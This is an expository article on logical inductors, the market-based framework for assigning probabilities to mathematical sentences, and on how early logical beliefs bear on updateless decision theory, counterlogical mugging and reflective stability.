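# Early Beliefs about Later Sentences: Logical Inductors and Their Trade-offs

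## How a logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them day by day as more proofs come in. It is used to study logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about sentences whose truth is already settled by axioms or by a computation not yet run. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) defined logical inductors, proved that they exist, and derived many of their properties from the definition alone. The work is also relevant to decision theory, because some decision theories require an agent to act on beliefs it held early about questions that come up only much later.

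The definition of π determines whether the sentence "the trillionth digit of π is even" is true, and a computer with the right program and enough time can find the answer. Someone who has not run the program could reasonably assign the sentence a probability of 50%, but ordinary probability theory does not allow this. It requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is even, this can be proved from the axioms of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". The sentence about the digit must then be as probable as "1 + 1 = 2". If the digit is odd, the same argument shows that the sentence must have probability zero.

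A hidden coin toss differs from the digit because no amount of thinking reveals how the coin landed. Bayes' theorem describes how to revise a belief about the coin after looking at it. The digit offers nothing to observe, so a belief about it should change with longer thinking.

An obvious fix is to enforce the law only once somebody has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues credit versions of this to Hacking in 1967 and Christiano in 2014, and point out that it doesn't settle which probabilities to assign before the proof is found. Their answer starts from the Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money however things turn out. The classic defence of probability theory is that anyone whose probabilities break its laws will accept such a set. This standard is too strict for logical questions, because a bookie can exploit the reasoner by knowing just one theorem that the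 reasoner doesn't. They weaken it by considering only bookies with limited computing power, and by counting a bookie as beating the reasoner only if it wins without limit while risking a fixed sum.

### Proofs, prices and worlds

The proofs come from a *deductive process*, a computable procedure that outputs a finite set of sentences $D_n$ on each day $n$. Each day's set contains the previous day's. In the standard example, $D_n$ is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most $n$ characters. The process is like mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a database.

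The reasoner's *belief state* on day $n$, written $P_n$, is a finite list of sentences, each with a rational probability. Sentences not on the list get probability 0 by default, so in an early belief state the probability of almost every mathematical sentence is a default rather than a considered judgment.

These probabilities are also prices. A share in a sentence $\phi$ pays one dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false. If $P_n(\phi) = 0.5$, anyone may buy or sell shares in $\phi$ on day $n$ at 50 cents each.

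To value a portfolio before the truth is known, Garrabrant and colleagues use *worlds*. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day $n$ if it makes everything in $D_n$ true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. A plausible world can still assign true to many false mathematical sentences. Until the deductive process settles whether the trillionth digit of π is even, the digit is even in some plausible worlds and odd in others, and a share in "even" is worth a dollar only in the worlds where the digit is even.

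### Traders and exploitation

A *trader* is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day $n$ names some sentences and gives, for each, a formula for how many shares to buy. The formula may depend on all prices so far, including today's, and a negative number means a sale. In symbols,

$$T_n = \xi_1\,(\phi_1 - P_n(\phi_1)) + \dots + \xi_k\,(\phi_k - P_n(\phi_k)),$$

where each bracket stands for one share bought at today's price and each $\xi_i$ is the formula for the quantity. Buying three shares at 40 cents and selling two shares of something else at 30 cents costs 60 cents net. The formulas may use prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, maximum and a form of division that never divides by zero. All of these are continuous, which turns out to matter a great deal.

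The only traders that count are the efficiently computable ones, whose program writes out the strategy for day $n$ in a number of steps polynomial in $n$. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter statement of the theory, describes the polynomial limit as not crucial to the definition. A stricter limit gives a cruder inductor that runs faster.

A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, measured on every day in every world plausible on that day, has a floor but no ceiling. Formally, the set

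$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n \,\Big\}$$

is bounded below and not bounded above. Suppose a market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader bought one share a day. Until the deductive process proves the sentence, the trader could be down 50 cents for each day so far. From the day of the proof its position improves by 50 cents a day, with no end. It has risked a finite sum for an unlimited return.

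A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. Suppose "$\phi$ or $\psi$" is a theorem, but neither $\phi$ nor $\psi$ is provable. A trader who buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents spends five dollars. Once the theorem is proved, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least ten dollars in all of them. The trader can make this profit by noticing that the two prices are inconsistent, without an opinion about which of the sentences are true.

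A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion*, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A market that satisfies this criterion is called a logical inductor.

### Building a market that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove, by giving an algorithm, that for every deductive process there is a computable sequence of belief states satisfying the criterion. It is not obvious that such a market exists, let alone that a computer could run one, because there are infinitely many traders, each reacts to the prices, and the prices must be set to account for all of their reactions.

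The algorithm first lists the traders by enumerating all pairs of a computer program and a polynomial. Each pair defines one trader. On day $n$, the trader's program runs on input $n$ for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If it outputs a valid trading strategy within that limit, the trader uses that strategy for the day. Otherwise, the trader makes no trades that day. The list includes every efficiently computable trader. The $k$-th trader may start trading only on day $k$, so the algorithm handles only finitely many traders on any given day.

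An arbitrary trader may lose an unlimited amount, and in a pool its losses could outweigh a good trader's profits. The algorithm therefore makes copies of each trader with budgets of one dollar, two dollars, three dollars and so on. Each copy places the original trader's orders unchanged as long as the original's losses stay within that budget in every plausible world. Suppose a copy with a one-dollar budget is down 70 cents in its worst plausible world and is about to place an order that would lose another 60 cents there. Only 30 cents remain, so the algorithm halves the order (assuming no other world requires a deeper cut). The copy stops trading from the next day, because the full order would have exceeded its budget. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so a copy with a large enough budget makes exactly the same trades.

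The algorithm then adds all the copies into one combined trader, giving weight $2^{-k-b}$ to the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$. That copy can lose at most $b$ dollars, and the sum of $2^{-k-b}\,b$ over all $k$ and $b$ is 2, so the combined trader never falls more than two dollars below zero. If any trader on the list exploited the market, one of its copies would gain without limit. The combined trader would receive a fixed positive fraction of that gain and lose at most two dollars on the other copies, so its gains would also be unlimited. Therefore, if the combined trader cannot exploit the market, no trader on the list can.

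What remains is to choose today's prices so that this one opponent makes nothing. Start with any prices for the sentences it might trade. If it would buy shares of $\phi$ at those prices, raise the price of $\phi$ by the number of shares ordered, stopping at one dollar. If it would sell, lower the price in the same way, stopping at zero:

$$\text{new price of } \phi = \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ \text{old price of } \phi + \text{shares of } \phi \text{ ordered})\big).$$

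This rule adds a price to a quantity of shares, which Garrabrant and colleagues admit is odd, but it works. It turns each list of prices into another list of prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. Price lists with entries between 0 and 1 form such a cube, so the rule leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader either does not trade $\phi$, buys it for a full dollar, or sells it for nothing, and none of these can make money in any world, plausible or not.

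The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches by brute force through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the combined trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$ in every world. Its gains over all days therefore total less than one dollar. Since the combined trader's worth is bounded above, it does not exploit the market, and so neither does any efficiently computable trader.

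Continuity guarantees that the fixed point exists. Without it, a trader could buy one share of $\phi$ whenever the price is under 50 cents and sell one share otherwise. At 49 cents it buys and profits if $\phi$ is true, and at 50 cents it sells and profits if $\phi$ is false. No price rules out a profit, because the trader jumps from buying to selling. A continuous strategy that switches from buying to selling must trade zero shares at some price in between, where it cannot profit.

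Requiring traders to be continuous also resolves a paradox. Let $\chi$ be the sentence "the market prices $\chi$ below 50 cents today". Any price under 50 cents makes $\chi$ true and its shares too cheap, and any price from 50 cents up makes it false and its shares too expensive. A trader who could react to arbitrarily small differences in price would always win, but continuous traders cannot do this. For a sequence of such sentences, one a day, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges to 50 cents, and stays so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

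The algorithm is impractical because its search is enormously slow and it has no way to choose which questions to spend computing time on. Its developers compare it with Solomonoff's theory of induction, an idealised and uncomputable method of predicting observations that has been useful as theory.

### One sentence, one trader

Let $\phi$ be "the trillionth digit of π is even", and consider a trader that buys shares of $\phi$ when the price is low and sells them when it is high. Garrabrant and colleagues use this strategy in a proof, and the prices below are example values. The trader never holds more than one share. Below 40 cents, it buys a fraction of the amount it still needs to own a full share. That fraction rises steadily as the price falls, and at 30 cents or less the trader buys the full amount. Above 60 cents it starts to sell, and at 70 cents or more it sells everything it has.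 Between 40 and 60 cents it does nothing.

Suppose a market lets the price of $\phi$ swing. The last two columns give the trader's net worth in dollars in worlds where $\phi$ is false and in worlds where it is true.

| Day | Price | Trade | Shares held | Cash | Worth if false | Worth if true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | buys 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.175 | −0.175 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.30 | buys 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.325 | −0.325 | 0.675 |
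| 4 | 0.65 | sells 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.70 | sells 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 |

After one swing, the trader holds no shares and has gained 35 cents, whatever the digit is. After a hundred swings, it has gained 35 dollars and has never been down more than 32.5 cents. If the swings never stop, the trader exploits the market.

If the algorithm sets prices against this trader alone, any price from 40 cents to a dollar is a fixed point while the trader holds nothing, because it doesn't buy at those prices and has nothing to sell. Once it holds half a share, the fixed points are the prices between 40 and 60 cents, and with a full share they are the prices from zero to 60 cents. These limits are blurred a little by the tolerance of $2^{-n}$, which is under a tenth of a cent by day 10. The price can still drift inside the band between 40 and 60 cents, but it cannot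 keep swinging across it forever.

With two traders in the pool the price becomes a compromise. Let the first order $0.5 - x$ shares when the price is $x$, and the second $0.8 - x$. Their total weights, summed over all budgets, are 1/2 and 1/4. The combined order is zero when

$$\tfrac12(0.5 - x) + \tfrac14(0.8 - x) = 0,$$

which gives $x = 0.6$. At 60 cents the first trader sells exactly what the second buys. Suppose this goes on over many similar sentences and most of them turn out true. The first trader loses, and its copies run out of money one after another, the smallest budgets first. Each further dollar of losses halves the weight it has left. After one dollar the price of the next such sentence is 65 cents, and after two it is 70 (provided the second trader has kept all its copies). This is how the market learns. Theorems affect the prices through the budgets, which depend on the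 worlds still plausible, and through traders whose programs run the deductive process for themselves.

### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that everything in this part holds for any logical inductor. Most of the proofs show that if a property failed, some efficient trader could exploit the market.

**Coherence in the limit.** The price of every sentence converges to a limit, written $P_\infty(\phi)$. If a price never settled, it would keep crossing some band, and the trader in the table, set to that band, could make unlimited profit, which a logical inductor rules out. The limits also obey the laws of probability. The limit is 1 for theorems and 0 for refutable sentences. If two sentences provably exclude each other, the limit for "one or the other" is the sum of their limits. Together the limits define a probability distribution over all worlds consistent with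 the axioms.

Coherence in the limit is easy to achieve, however. A reasoner could give every sentence probability 0 and raise it to 1 when a proof appears, and every theorem would eventually have probability 1. The interesting guarantees concern the probabilities assigned before a proof is found.

**Timely learning.** Let $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ be a sequence of theorems that some program can write down efficiently, with $\phi_n$ taking time polynomial in $n$. Then

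$$P_n(\phi_n) \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

The proofs can be arbitrarily long. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. Each instance, "on input $n$ the output is 0, 1 or 2", can be proved by running the program, though that might take until long after day $n$. The instances are still easy to write down, and from some point on the inductor gives the $n$-th instance a probability near 1 by day $n$. Otherwise a trader could keep making money by buying underpriced instances, waiting for each to pay out, and buying again.

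A similar theorem covers patterns that are only statistical. Let $\phi_n$ be "the $10^n$-th digit of π is even", so $\phi_{12}$ is about the trillionth digit. These sentences are short, but suppose that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence where the proportion of even digits differs from half. Then $P_n(\phi_n)$ converges to 0.5. Ordinary probability theory could not give this answer, though it rests on an unproved assumption about π. Relations between sentences also carry over to their prices. If exactly one of three sentences is true for each $n$, and a program can generate the triples efficiently, the sum of their prices on day $n$ converges to 1 as $n$ grows, even if nobody can tell which sentence is true.

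**Non-dogmatism.** If the axioms do not prove $\phi$, then $P_\infty(\phi) < 1$, and if they do not refute it, then $P_\infty(\phi) > 0$. The trader behind this result starts with a dollar and spends 50 cents on a share of $\phi$ when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price sank to zero, the trader would own an unlimited number of shares for one dollar in total, and since no proof ever refutes $\phi$, there is always a plausible world in which they all pay out. The limit for a sentence that the axioms do not refute is at least a fixed constant times $2^{-\kappa(\phi)}$, where $\kappa(\phi)$ is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints $\phi$.

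This open-mindedness keeps an inductor from becoming certain of some true generalisations. For any computable function $f$, an inductor over Peano arithmetic assigns probability approaching 1, as $n$ grows, to the claim that no proof of a contradiction exists within $f(n)$ symbols. But if arithmetic is consistent, its probability that no such proof exists at any length stays below 1 even in the limit, because the axioms cannot prove that claim. Some such limitation is unavoidable, because no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also approach certainty in every true generalisation as it checks more instances.

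**Trust in later beliefs.** Prices are themselves the outputs of a computation, so there are sentences about them, and the inductor has beliefs about its own future beliefs. Let $f(n)$ be a later day, where $f$ may grow very fast provided that computing $f(n)$ takes time polynomial in $f(n)$ itself. For any efficiently generated sequence $\phi_n$,

$$P_n(\phi_n) - E_n\big[P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\big] \to 0,$$

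where $E_n$ is the expected value according to the prices of day $n$. In the long run an inductor does not price a sentence low today while expecting to price it high later. The stronger result, which Garrabrant and colleagues call self-trust, concerns what the inductor would believe if it learned that its later probability will exceed some threshold $p_n$. Let $I_n$ be a quantity that is 0 when $P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)$ is at or below $p_n$, 1 when it is clearly above, and rises continuously in between over a narrow interval. Then

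$$E_n[\phi_n \cdot I_n] \ \gtrsim\ p_n \cdot E_n[I_n],$$

with $\phi_n$ counting as 1 if true and 0 if false, and with $\gtrsim$ allowing a shortfall that shrinks to zero. Roughly, given that it will later believe $\phi_n$ with probability above 95%, the inductor already gives $\phi_n$ at least 95%. The gradual $I_n$ is there for a reason. Let $\phi_n$ be "on day $f(n)$ my price will be below 50 cents". Given a later price of exactly 50 cents, $\phi_n$ is false, and an inductor that trusted its later price to the last decimal would be wrong. Note also that the sentences here must be ones a program can write down by about day $n$. The theorem concerns what more thinking will do to beliefs about questions already on the table.

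All of these guarantees are asymptotic. They describe what happens as $n$ grows without bound, but don't give a day by which a probability must be accurate. No computable rule could give one for every theorem. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin $\varepsilon > 0$ and output a deadline after which the sentence, if it is a theorem, always has probability above $1 - \varepsilon$. Then one could decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also searching for a margin and a day past its deadline on which the probability is still too low. The first search succeeds for every theorem, and by non-dogmatism the second succeeds for every other sentence. But no program can decide provability in arithmetic, so no program can compute the deadlines.

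The criterion also doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices on finitely many days are replaced in any way. For example, one could set every price on day 23 to zero. An inductor may also assign 3% probability to a sentence about the trillionth digit of π on day 12, for no reason, and still satisfy every theorem above.

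## Why a later decision can depend on earlier mathematical beliefs

An arbitrary price on day 12 does no lasting damage to an inductor's beliefs, because later prices replace it. The price matters much more if an agent keeps acting on its day-12 beliefs after it has learned better. In some situations, an agent with this habit does better on average than one without it, even though the habit sounds like a mistake. The standard example uses a coin.

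### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagined a being named Omega that never lies and can predict what anyone would do in any situation. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. (These sums come from Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), *Understanding Trust*. Nesov used $100 and $10,000.) The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed heads, when Omega is asking for the money and the agent will gain nothing by paying.

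Let $p$ be the probability of the rewarding side, which here is tails. A policy of paying when asked is worth

$$100p - 10(1-p) = 110p - 10$$

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Before the toss $p$ is 1/2 and paying is worth $45. After the agent has seen heads, $p$ is 0 and paying is worth −$10. Both calculations are correct, and the disagreement is about which value of $p$ should govern the decision. Paying breaks even at $p = 1/11$, or about 9%.

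One commenter on Nesov's post defended paying by imagining the other outcome, in which the coin lands tails and Omega explains that it would have paid out if it hadn't predicted a refusal. The agent would then wish it were the kind of agent that pays, and being that kind of agent means paying when Omega asks. Another commenter replied that the agent has already lost the toss, so paying now cannot raise its chance of a reward.

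A symmetric version of the game makes this reply harder to accept. Omega asks for $10 whichever way the coin lands, then gives $100 to anyone who would also have paid if it had landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $90 every time, while one that always refuses gains nothing. Yet however the coin lands, the refuser can still argue that it cannot affect what it would have done on the other side, so keeping the $10 leaves it $10 better off.

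Other commenters objected that there might just as well be a "No-mega", which rewards people who would refuse Omega. If No-mega also pays $100, and the agent meets it with probability $r$ and Omega otherwise, paying is worth $45(1-r)$ and refusing is worth $100r$, so paying is the better policy when $r$ is below 9/29, or about 31%. The objection doesn't show that paying is wrong, but it does show that the agent needs an early probability of meeting No-mega as well as one for the coin.

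### Replacing the coin with a digit of π

In *counterlogical mugging*, Omega uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it is odd, Omega pays the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid had it been even. The reason to pay is the reward the agent would have received had a mathematical fact been different. A coin could have landed the other way, but the digit is the same in every possible world.

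A 2012 post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, describes a version in which the agent must fix its decision algorithm before it can calculate the digit. It will have the resources to calculate it by the time Omega makes the offer. The post, which is explicitly speculative, suggests that someone who now gives even odds to the two parities would probably want an algorithm that pays later, even given a proof that the digit has the losing parity.

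The formula is the same as for the coin, except that $p$ is now the early probability that the digit is odd. If $p$ is 50%, paying is worth $45, and if $p$ is 3%, paying is worth −$6.70. Two agents could therefore face the same request, hold the same proof and want money equally, but act differently because they had assigned different probabilities to the same sentence long before. The logical induction criterion allows either probability, so it doesn't determine whether such an agent pays.

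When the digit is odd, Omega needs to know what the agent would do if it were even, but it is less clear what Omega should calculate to find this out. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* pointed out that the question may have no answer if the agent checks the digit, because the check would reveal that the digit is odd. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) has difficulty at the same step. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, also found no satisfactory formal account of "logical counterfactuals", which describe what would follow if a given program produced a different output.

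Omega could avoid this problem by telling a simulated copy of the agent that the digit is even, but this works only if the copy doesn't check. Omega could also edit the copy's program so that the routine for computing the digit returns a false answer. But an agent may compute the same digit in several ways, some of them hard to recognise, and if Omega misses one, the copy will get contradictory results.

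A third version avoids impossible worlds. At an early time, neither Omega nor the agent can compute the digit. Omega estimates the probability $q$ that the agent will later pay if the digit turns out to be even, and commits to that number. Later, both can compute the digit. If it is even, the agent may pay $10 or refuse. If it is odd, Omega pays $100 with probability $q$. Here $q$ is an ordinary conditional probability, because Omega doesn't yet know the digit when it makes the estimate. If Omega predicts well, $q$ is close to 1 for an agent whose policy is to pay, and at even odds that policy is again worth about $45. The difficulty of defining logical counterfactuals therefore affects only some forms of the problem.

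### Choosing an action or a whole policy

Under *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent should do what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Demski and colleagues distinguish two versions. In both, $P$ is the agent's prior (its probabilities before any observations) and $u$ is its utility.

UDT1.0 chooses one action at a time. When the agent observes $o$, it takes the action $a$ that maximises

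$$E_P\big[u \mid \text{the agent responds to } o \text{ with } a\big].$$

The agent uses the observation $o$ only to identify which response it is choosing, not to revise $P$. In counterfactual mugging, $o$ is Omega's request, and since $P$ still gives tails a probability of 1/2, the agent pays.

UDT1.1 chooses a *policy*, which is a complete list of responses to all possible observations:

$$f^* = \arg\max_f\, E_P\big[u \mid \text{the agent's policy is } f\big].$$

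The agent then responds to $o$ with $f^*(o)$. Dai introduced this version because UDT1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it believes that its other choice is green with probability $g$, regardless of what it chooses now, green is worth $10g$ and red is worth $5(1-g)$. Red is worth more whenever $g$ is below 1/3, so UDT1.0 can choose red both times and get only $5. UDT1.1 compares whole policies, so it chooses green both times.

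Soares and Fallenstein give a general argument for choosing policies. An agent that does so can always pick the policy of acting as if it had updated on its observations, but an agent that has already updated cannot always act as if it had chosen a policy beforehand.

The drawback is the number of policies. An agent that chooses between two actions ten times, with one yes-or-no observation between consecutive choices, must plan for 1,023 situations, so it has $2^{1023}$ policies, a number with 308 digits. Demski and colleagues therefore regard UDT1.0 as the more realistic model, because a powerful agent has to do some of its thinking when a situation arises.

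Neither formula explains where the probabilities come from. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy $f$ as

$$EU(f) = \sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E),$$

where $E$ ranges over the ways the world might go, $U(E)$ is the utility of each, and $M(f,E)$ is the probability of $E$ if the agent adopts $f$. Dai's name for $M$ was the agent's "mathematical intuition". It is a placeholder for a method of handling logical uncertainty, which UDT assumes and doesn't provide.

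The agent's decision can depend on when it consults this intuition. In McAllister's statement of UDT1.1, the agent works out the best policy before it receives any input, so all its probabilities date from then. In Dai's original version, the agent consults its mathematical intuition after the input arrives. If it has had time to compute the trillionth digit by then, it will give the other parity a probability near zero and refuse to pay, even though it never updated on an observation in the usual sense. An agent that is updateless about coins can still be fully updated about arithmetic, so to be updateless about both, it must also use its mathematical beliefs from an earlier date.

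### A problem with a hidden bit

In 2017 Garrabrant showed how this causes trouble for an agent whose beliefs come from a logical inductor. In round $n$, a bit $b$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. He represents the bits in the inductor's language by sentences that the axioms of arithmetic neither prove nor refute, and gives these sentences random truth values. The agent learns $b$ before it acts. A predictor with a far more powerful inductor learns $b$ only much later. Until then it gives each value a probability of 1/2, but it can accurately predict what the agent would do for either value.

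The agent chooses a number $A$, either 5 or 10, and receives

$$U = \frac{A + 100\,b\,Q(A = 5 \mid b = 0)}{1000},$$

where $Q(A = 5 \mid b = 0)$ is the predictor's probability that the agent chooses 5 if the bit is 0. The agent gets a small payment for its own choice. When the bit is 1, it also gets a large bonus if the predictor expects it to choose 5 in the other case.

If the agent sees that the bit is 0, the bonus is multiplied by zero, so choosing 10 earns more than choosing 5. If it sees that the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what it would have done after seeing a 0. Its present choice doesn't affect that, so 10 again earns more. An agent that updates on the bit therefore learns to choose 10 almost every time. The predictor predicts this, so the bonus is close to zero and the agent earns about 0.010 per round. With an accurate predictor, the four possible policies earn the following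 amounts.

| Policy | Payoff if bit is 0 | Payoff if bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| always 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| 10 if the bit is 1, 5 if it is 0 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| 5 if the bit is 1, 10 if it is 0 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

The best policy earns almost six times as much as the updating agent does. It requires the agent to give up 0.005 when it sees a 0, even though it then knows that it will get no bonus. As in counterfactual mugging, this is worthwhile only if the early probability of the rewarding case is high enough, which here means above 1/21.

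Garrabrant admits that the problem looks contrived but argues that the pattern is common. For example, someone with no secret may refuse to discuss a subject, even though refusing is socially awkward, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do have one. He also mentions poker, where a player's bet on a weak hand affects what opponents infer from the player's bets on strong hands.

A Bayesian agent could solve the problem with UDT. Its current beliefs are its prior conditioned on the evidence, so it can go back to the prior, where $b$ still has probability 1/2, and choose a policy there. The prices of a logical inductor can't be separated into a prior and evidence in this way. The traders' budgets already reflect what the traders have learned, and there is no separate record of what the market would believe without one particular fact. Garrabrant concluded that nobody knew how to combine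 UDT with logical uncertainty. He listed this as one of two obstacles for decision theories based on logical inductors. The other is that an agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take.

### Why an agent would want to bind itself

Just before it learns the bit, the updating agent can work out that it will choose 10 in either case and earn 0.010, while the best policy would earn 0.0575 on average. If it could rewrite its own program to choose 5 on seeing a 0, and the predictor would take the new program into account, it would want to do so, and would give up as much as 0.0475 per round for the chance. An agent following this decision procedure would therefore choose to replace it. A procedure that doesn't lead to its own replacement is *reflectively stable*.

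Demski and colleagues prove a stability result for UDT1.1 on the assumption that the world is fair, meaning that payoffs depend on what an agent does and not on how it thinks. For example, payoffs may depend on whether the agent walks east, but not on whether it runs on C++ or Python. For any policy that includes self-rewriting, some policy without it produces the same outward behaviour and, by fairness, is worth exactly as much, so rewriting is never strictly better. For UDT1.0, they also have to rule out coordination traps like the one with the two buttons. They describe these results as mathematical sketches. The proofs use a single prior $P$ throughout, so they don't apply to an agent whose $P$ changes as it discovers theorems.

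In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen explains the instability as a change in what the agent cares about. To choose an action, an agent multiplies the utility of the result in each world by the probability of that world. Halving a world's probability therefore affects the agent's choices in the same way as caring half as much about everything that happens there. Benson-Tilsen calls an agent's weights on different worlds its "caring measure". Before the toss, the agent in counterfactual mugging will trade $10 in the heads world for $100 in the tails world. After it sees heads, it won't give up any money for the tails world. The earlier agent therefore sees its successor as having different goals, and has a reason to restrain it.

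For coins, the agent can avoid this by choosing its policy with a fixed prior. Benson-Tilsen repeats the argument for mathematics. An agent with limited computing power would have to know every theorem to give zero weight to every impossible world, which it can't do. It must therefore give some weight both to worlds where the trillionth digit is odd and to worlds where it is even. When it computes the digit, one of these weights drops to zero, and the agent's goals appear to have changed again.

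The earlier agent doesn't yet know which of the two worlds is impossible, and by its own calculation it still gains by binding its successor. The later agent can reasonably be described as thinking that nothing of value has changed: the tails world could have been real, whereas it was wrong to give any weight to an impossible world, and the proof corrected its error. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post concedes that a caring measure apparently can't stay fixed if the agent has to learn logical facts, and wonders whether maximising expected utility is the wrong ideal.

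Benson-Tilsen's open problem is to find a *thin logical prior*, a computable set of beliefs about logical facts that an agent can keep using to choose its policies, however much it learns. Thinking for longer may make these beliefs more precise, but it must not make them penalise worlds in which a newly computed fact is false. The prior must also predict the consequences of different policies, and the agent must be able to benefit from computations it runs later.

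These requirements are in tension because a policy's consequences often depend on long computations. Putting the computations inside the policy partly resolves this. The agent can adopt the policy "compute the digit, and pay if it is even", and it can evaluate this policy with its prior without knowing the digit. But the prior must still include sensible beliefs about what Omega will predict and pay, which are also facts about computations. A logical inductor doesn't meet the first requirement, because its traders learn logical facts internally and this changes its prices.

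Benson-Tilsen distinguishes a thin prior from a "small" one, a finite belief state that the agent computes once and uses to decide which computations to run next. An agent with a small prior is probably stable, but only trivially, because all anyone can say about its behaviour is that it does whatever looked best at one early moment. Benson-Tilsen would accept a small prior that contained enough information for the agent to learn well from later computations, if people understood the prior well enough to predict its consequences.

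### The third digit and the trillionth

The third digit of π, counting the 3 before the decimal point, is 4. If Omega asked for $10 because this digit is even, and would have paid $100 had it been odd, few people would hand over the money. Soon after the digit version of the problem appeared, someone raised this objection, asking whether an agent that pays based on the 10,000th digit should also pay because 0 is even.

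The same definition fixes both digits, so an odd third digit is mathematically no more impossible than a wrong value for the trillionth. Someone who refuses to pay over the third digit because the alternative is impossible should therefore also refuse over the trillionth. That position is consistent, but an agent that holds it will still want to bind itself to pay if it expects Omega's request and has not yet computed the trillionth digit.

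Benson-Tilsen's answer depends on what the agent knew at the start. Omega can't use mathematical facts built into the prior to get money from the agent. If the early probability of an odd third digit is zero, a policy of paying is worth −$10, and no earlier version of the agent would have wanted to commit to it. Only facts that the agent learns later create the conflict. This explains the intuition, but it makes the right action depend on which date counts as the start. Everyone who knows the third digit of π once didn't, and few would accept that they ought to pay because they would have agreed to the bet at the age of five. If the starting date is late enough, the agent has already computed the trillionth digit and should refuse there too. Choosing the date partly means deciding how much thinking time the problem allows before the agent has to commit.

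Proof length offers another possible distinction. Adding the false statement "the third digit of π is odd" to the axioms of arithmetic produces a contradiction within a few steps, after which every statement is provable. If the false statement is about the trillionth digit, the shortest contradiction may be enormously long, and a much shorter proof may show what the agent would do. We can then define the agent's counterfactual action as the one with the short proof. Two different actions can't both have short proofs, because together they would give a short contradiction. This definition gives a usable answer to "what if the trillionth digit were odd?" but not to "what if the third digit were odd?" The difference is one of degree, though, so someone has to choose a cutoff for what counts as short.

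Both approaches assume that the early agent had considered the trillionth digit and formed a belief about it, such as a probability of 50%. A logical inductor may not have done so. If the sentence "the trillionth digit of π is odd" wasn't on its early list, the default probability is 0, and an agent using that number would refuse to pay because it had never considered the question. It would also refuse over the third digit, but there the reason would be that it already knew the answer.

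## What an early belief state contains and what it would need to answer

Adding the missing sentences to an early belief state would not make it trustworthy, because the logical induction criterion allows any change to finitely many days, including every early day an agent might rely on. The proof is short but depends on a condition that matters once a belief state assigns probabilities to infinitely many sentences.

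### Changing finitely many days

Let $P$ and $P'$ be markets whose prices agree from day $N$ onward, and suppose a trader $T$ exploits $P$. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a trader $T'$ that exploits $P'$. $T$ itself may not exploit $P'$, because its orders can depend on prices from before day $N$. For example, $T$ might use the day-1 price of $\phi$ to decide how many shares to buy every day. If that price is different in $P'$, $T$ will place different orders forever.

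They therefore give $T'$ a table of the prices in $P$ before day $N$. Wherever a formula in $T$ refers to one of those prices, $T'$ uses the number in the table. From day $N$ on, $T'$ places the same orders in $P'$ as $T$ places in $P$, and at the same prices. Their results can differ only because of trades before day $N$. There are finitely many of these, so for some constant $C$,

$$\Big|\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i(P)\Big) - W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T'_i(P')\Big) \Big| \le C$$

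on every day $n$ and in every world $W$, where $T_i(P)$ is the trade that $T$ makes in market $P$ on day $i$. If the net worth of $T$ has a floor and no ceiling, so does the net worth of $T'$. Therefore, if $P$ is not a logical inductor, neither is $P'$, and the same argument works with the two markets swapped.

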